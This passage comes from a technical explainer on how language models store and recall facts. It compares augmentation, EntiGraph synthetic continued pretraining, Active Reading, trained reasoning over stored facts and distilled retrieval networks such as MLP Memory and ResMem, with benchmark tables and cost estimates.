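If a model could use a fact freely from its weights, none of these search errors would matter for that fact. The models in the earlier experiments couldn't do this with reversed or combined facts. But the masking results suggest that weights can hold the answers, and that the models failed because of how they learned the facts. An ordinary left-to-right model might therefore catch up if it had better training text or time to reason.

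### Adding inferences to the training text

Gemini could reverse invented facts when they were in its input, but not when it had learned them by fine-tuning. To make up for this, Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model the training text in its input, had it write down what follows from the text, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This is a form of *augmentation*.

In *local augmentation*, the model reads one sentence and writes rephrased and reversed versions of it. "Ilse Varnhem designed the Korrin lighthouse" might become "The architect of the Korrin lighthouse is Ilse Varnhem". In *global augmentation*, the model has the whole training set in its input and writes what follows from combining one document with the others. Only global augmentation could add that Varnhem's lighthouse stands on Osmer, because that conclusion requires two documents.

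On the celebrity reversals, fine-tuning on the augmented text worked about as well as having the data in context, while plain fine-tuning scored close to zero. Augmented fine-tuning did better than having the data in context on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms, and many parts of the semantic structure benchmark, though the benchmark's category holdouts remained hard. Global augmentation was generally the best single method on that benchmark, by a small margin.

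The layout of the added text mattered too. When a document states a fact in several ways, the model can predict the later versions from the earlier ones, so training on the later versions probably adds little to what the weights store. Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences, each a separate training example, improved the results, although splitting the original documents sometimes made the results worse.

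These results don't show that the model has learned to reverse what it stores, because the instructions for local augmentation included examples of reversals. The researchers had therefore anticipated the kind of question in the test. Like masking, augmentation turns a latent test into an explicit one.

### Expanding a small collection of documents

The same idea can teach a model the contents of a few hundred documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) applies it to 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write a new text about how each pair and each group of three are related. A document with 20 entities yields 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand the collection to 455 million tokens, then trained Llama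 3 8B on the result.

| Model | Accuracy on four-option questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, closed-book | 39.49% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, closed-book | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.35% |
| Trained on the EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.60% |

Training with EntiGraph produced 80% as much gain as retrieval. Training on the original documents alone left the model worse than before, and training on repeated paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. EntiGraph's gain can't come only from what GPT-4 already knew about these books, because GPT-4 scored just 51.30% without the texts.

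It may seem odd that rewriting a text can teach a model more than the text itself. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which training stores only the links it sees. There are V entities, and the source states a link from any one entity to any other with probability λ/V. EntiGraph picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links leads from one to the other, it adds a direct link from the start of the chain to every entity along it. As the generated text grows, the share of pairs the model knows approaches (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of:

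ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the source states only 0.2% of the links. Here ρ is about 0.20, so the share of known links rises towards 63%. The remaining links never appear because the source doesn't imply them. Progress also slows, because pairs that lie on many chains tend to come up early and the others take much longer.

The links in this model have a direction, so it doesn't explain how EntiGraph could help with reversals. EntiGraph itself works on one document at a time, so it would not connect Varnhem to Osmer if the two facts were in separate documents, although a model trained on its output might.

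### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model propose its own ways to study each document, such as a timeline, a quiz or a comparison with something familiar, instead of using a fixed recipe. The model then applies each one and trains on the resulting text. In one version, the prompt also includes a description of the upcoming test, such as a trivia competition, and the model first generates questions the test might include.

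The researchers generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. SimpleWikiQA is the part of SimpleQA with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. The last two rows are oracle conditions, with the right documents in the input:

| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
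| No further training | 7.42% | 3.93% | 6.00% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 18.43% | 10.49% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 43.87% | 17.64% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.87% | 44.23% | 17.16% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33% | 66.18% | 26.83% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.25% | 61.49% | 25.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the right documents | 65.85% | 84.71% | 44.36% |
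| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the right documents | 90.55% | 92.49% | 57.43% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the model scored as well from its weights as it did with oracle retrieval. This reflects the model's limited ability to use the documents as much as the success of the training, because the 70-billion-parameter model scored 25 points higher with the same documents. On FinanceBench, putting the text in the input still worked much better than relying on the weights. Lin and colleagues attribute this to questions that need further reasoning, but there was also an 18-point gap on questions that only require finding information.

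Active Reading produced more varied text than the other training methods, which the researchers consider the more likely reason for its advantage. The advantage doesn't come from stating more of the answers. In a sample of 100 questions, generated questions and answers stated slightly more of the answers than Active Reading did, yet taught the model less.

Adding other Wikipedia articles to make the training set 4 and then 16 times larger also substantially reduced accuracy on SimpleWikiQA, even though the largest set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate and mixing in a large share of ordinary pretraining text reversed most of this loss.

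They then applied the method to all 6 million articles, training a model called WikiExpert on 8 trillion tokens, half of them from Active Reading. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But Fang and colleagues reached 74.0% with Llama 3.1 8B by giving it retrieved and reranked documents. By the 6ND formula, WikiExpert's training took about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 270 times as many as Fang and colleagues needed to embed their whole datastore.

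### Closed-book models that beat a real retriever

For small collections, newer training methods can do better than retrieval. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that EntiGraph, Active Reading and generated questions all levelled off at lower accuracy than retrieval on the collection that Yang and colleagues used. Mixing equal amounts of generated questions and Active Reading documents kept accuracy rising. Asking for each document to focus on a particular generated question raised accuracy further.

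Their retrieval system was a strong one. It ranked 128 chunks with an 8-billion-parameter reranker and gave the best eight to the reader.

| Test | Model | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Articles and stories | Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
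| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial filings | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| Financial filings | Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

The closed-book models scored higher in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The financial test has only 150 questions, so Llama's lead there is about seven questions. The comparison also favours training, because a larger model wrote most of the training text but did not help the reader in the retrieval system. Even after the models were trained heavily on a few hundred documents, adding retrieval from those documents improved all six scores, by as much as nine points on the medical records.

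One of their experiments suggests why questions and documents work well together. Adding generated questions about medical records to documents about the stories improved accuracy on the stories. The questions contain nothing about the stories, so they must have taught the model something about how to recall and use a stored fact.

### Reasoning over stored facts

Models can also learn this skill directly. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* describes how its researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall stored facts in writing before it answers. They used two invented bodies of knowledge, each with 350 categories and 7,140 documents, and trained in three stages:

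1. **Store the facts.** They fine-tuned the model on the documents of both bodies.
2. **Show it how to recall.** A separate Gemini model wrote examples of reasoning for ten questions about the first body. It knew the right answers but had to write as if it were discovering them. While thinking about an entity, it could recall only facts with that entity as the subject, which is the direction in which weights recall them most easily. The examples also included mistakes followed by corrections.
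3. **Reward correct answers.** The model practised on 974 questions about the first body, and reinforcement learning made the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

The second body appeared only in the first stage. Its questions had a different label, which kept the model from rehearsing those facts while it trained on the first body.

For comparison, the researchers trained one model by plain fine-tuning and another with global augmentation of the first body. Both were then also trained with reinforcement learning but answered without reasoning, so the rewards alone can't explain any advantage of the reasoning model. A third comparison model had the entire training set in its input. Every model had to list all the correct answers to each question instead of picking one.

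On the first body, reasoning did much better than augmentation when the model could reach the answer by chaining facts. On syllogisms, it did almost as well as having the data in context. It also helped with reversals when another chain of facts led to the same conclusion, and with categories the model had read only one fact about, if the question started from that category.

The two methods differed most clearly on the second body of knowledge, where augmenting the first body brought no improvement over plain fine-tuning, while the reasoning model did about as well as on the first. Augmentation adds particular conclusions to the weights, so it can't help with facts that nobody augmented. Reasoning is a procedure that the model can apply to any fact it can recall. The transfer has limits, however, because the second body had the same hierarchical shape as the first, although its names were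 new and its kinds of properties were mostly new.

### Guessing and checking a reversed fact

On strict reversals, where there is no other chain of facts to follow, the reasoning model scored well below the model with the data in context. Augmentation did better than reasoning on strict reversals from the first body of data, probably because the generated text contained the test questions. That advantage disappeared on the second body.

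The reasoning model still did better than plain fine-tuning. It guessed names and checked the description it recalled for each, so it never had to recall a name from a description. In one example, the question was which record-breaking free-diver had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model went through more than 20 fictional celebrities, recalling each one's description and rejecting it, until it reached Dominic Mullins and recognised the match.

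This requires the model to first generate the right name. The dataset has only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce them at random. A model that lists 25 of the 120 names without any clues has a 21% chance of including the right one. If it listed 25 out of 10,000 architects, the chance would be 0.25%, although a real question usually contains clues that narrow the search.

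The checks are also unreliable. In the Kraken example, the model attributed the same detective series to two different people and the discovery of the same ancient city to two others, although each description in the dataset belongs to only one person. If the model made this kind of mistake about the right person, it would reject the correct answer.

Calderon and colleagues found related behaviour with real facts from pretraining. Models could recognise the answers to reversed questions even when they couldn't produce them, and reasoning reduced the gap between the two directions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the association but couldn't recall it in one direction. However, a model may check a suggested name by using the direction it knows, so recognition alone is weak evidence that the weights store the fact in both directions.

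### Training a network to replace the retriever

A different approach uses the retriever only during training. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, built a nearest-neighbour datastore from Wikipedia and recorded which next words it predicted for each context. They then trained a separate network of about a billion parameters to make the same predictions from the language model's internal state. Training a network to imitate another system is called *distillation*. At test time, the system mixes this network's predictions with the language model's, as a kNN-LM mixes in predictions from its datastore.

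By their estimate, a datastore for 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes and the network 4 gigabytes. The combined system produced its first token 2.5 times as fast as one that retrieved five documents, and its speed doesn't depend on how much text the network has learned from. These are the scores with Mistral 7B:

| Method | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | Average |
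|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.63 | 29.28 | 57.65 | 32.09 | 20.96 | 32.12 |
| Further training on Wikipedia | 12.16 | 34.06 | 61.21 | 29.18 | 16.04 | 30.53 |
| Nearest-neighbour datastore | 21.05 | 30.51 | 57.77 | 32.33 | 21.20 | 32.57 |
| Retrieved documents | 22.56 | 24.90 | 54.21 | 35.47 | 29.77 | 33.38 |
| MLP Memory | 25.20 | 37.45 | 60.99 | 32.54 | 24.14 | 36.06 |

The network outperformed the datastore it was imitating, perhaps partly because it smooths out the datastore's worst errors. In examples chosen by Wei and colleagues, the network gave the rare surname "Bradley" a probability of 0.75, about the same as the datastore's 0.74, while the model alone gave it 0.01. The network gave an ordinary "in" a probability of 0.44, while the datastore gave it only 0.01.

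Its advantage over retrieved documents is less certain. Documents were clearly better on HotpotQA, which combines facts from two articles. The retrieval baseline was also probably weak. It lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 23.18% to 14.60%, whereas Shao and colleagues had raised the same model's accuracy from 26.6% to 34.6% with Wikipedia.

The gain was also much smaller in a later test. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) trained MLP Memory for Mistral 7B with its official code, but for one pass through Wikipedia instead of the five listed in the original settings. On the four question sets that both studies scored by exact match, the average gain was 0.5 points, compared with 4.8 in the original study. The shorter training may explain part of the difference.

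### Learning from a model that reads the documents

Han and colleagues think that imitating a nearest-neighbour search is the wrong goal. The search gave a single word at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions, while the language model did so at only 22%. A network that learns this certainty by imitating the search can override correct answers.

In their own method, ResMem, the teacher is the same language model with retrieved passages in its input. The student sees no passages, and a small network learns to adjust the student's predictions until they match the teacher's. A setting γ controls the strength of the adjustment. If the network learned its task perfectly, the final prediction would be:

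p(y | x) ∝ p_LM(y | x)^(1−γ) · p_target(y | x)^γ

Here p_LM is the language model's own prediction, and p_target is mostly the teacher's prediction, mixed with the word that actually came next. If γ = 0.3 and p_LM makes the right word three times as probable as a wrong one, p_target would have to make the wrong word about 13 times as probable as the right one to change the answer.

Over 38,627 questions, the two networks changed few answers:

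| Network | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | 0.39 points |
| ResMem | 704 | 381 | 0.84 points |

ResMem does less damage, but it corrects under 2% of the answers. It is also uncertain whether adjusting the model's predictions works better than mixing in separate ones. When both kinds of network learned from the same teacher, the one that adjusts predictions scored only 0.12 points higher on a word-overlap measure, which could be chance. It kept more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

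Neither study tested strict reversals. A nearest-neighbour datastore keeps each fact in the order the original text states it, so a network that imitates the datastore has no obvious way to learn the reverse. A teacher that reads whole passages could in principle supply reversed predictions, but only if the training text contains places where they are needed.

### Comparing the costs

Each method moves the work to a different stage:

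| Method | Work before the first question | Extra work for each question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | generating and training on a much larger text | little or none | the new text has to anticipate the question |
| Trained reasoning | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | writing out the recalled facts | strict reversals need a lucky guess |
| Distilled retriever | running a retriever over the text and training a network | a small extra network | it corrects few answers |
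| Retrieval | embedding and storing the text | searching and reading a longer input | the search has to find the right item |

The price of augmentation depends on the model's size. From their fitted curves, the researchers behind *Synthetic Mixed Training* estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as much generated text as original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as much. Their largest run generated 700 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model and trained an 8-billion-parameter one on them. With 2 operations per parameter and token for generating, and 6 for training, this takes:

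2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10⁸) + 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

Whether the training takes more compute than reading retrieved chunks depends on how many questions the system will answer. If each chunk has 500 tokens, reading eight of them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, so the reading would use as much compute as the training after about two million questions. If an equally large reranker also reads 128 chunks for every question, as theirs did, the figure drops to about 120,000.

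Reasoning, by contrast, requires extra computation for every question. In the Kraken example, the model wrote several hundred words to produce a two-word name. A model also writes its reasoning one token at a time but can process retrieved text in parallel, so reasoning can be slower than reading even when it uses fewer tokens.

A distilled network adds a small delay to each answer. ResMem made Mistral 7B 8.6% slower when the model handled 16 questions at once and 16.3% slower when it handled one at a time. Training the distilled network still requires a corpus and a retriever. For about a sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, ResMem's training needed 32 gigabytes of stored material, compared with 602 gigabytes for the nearest-neighbour version.

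Facts are also harder to update with all the methods that rely on weights. If it turned out that someone else had designed the Korrin lighthouse, the owner of a datastore could correct one sentence. After augmentation, the old claim might survive in hundreds of generated texts and in the weights trained on them. A reasoning model would recall the outdated fact and draw logically valid conclusions from it.
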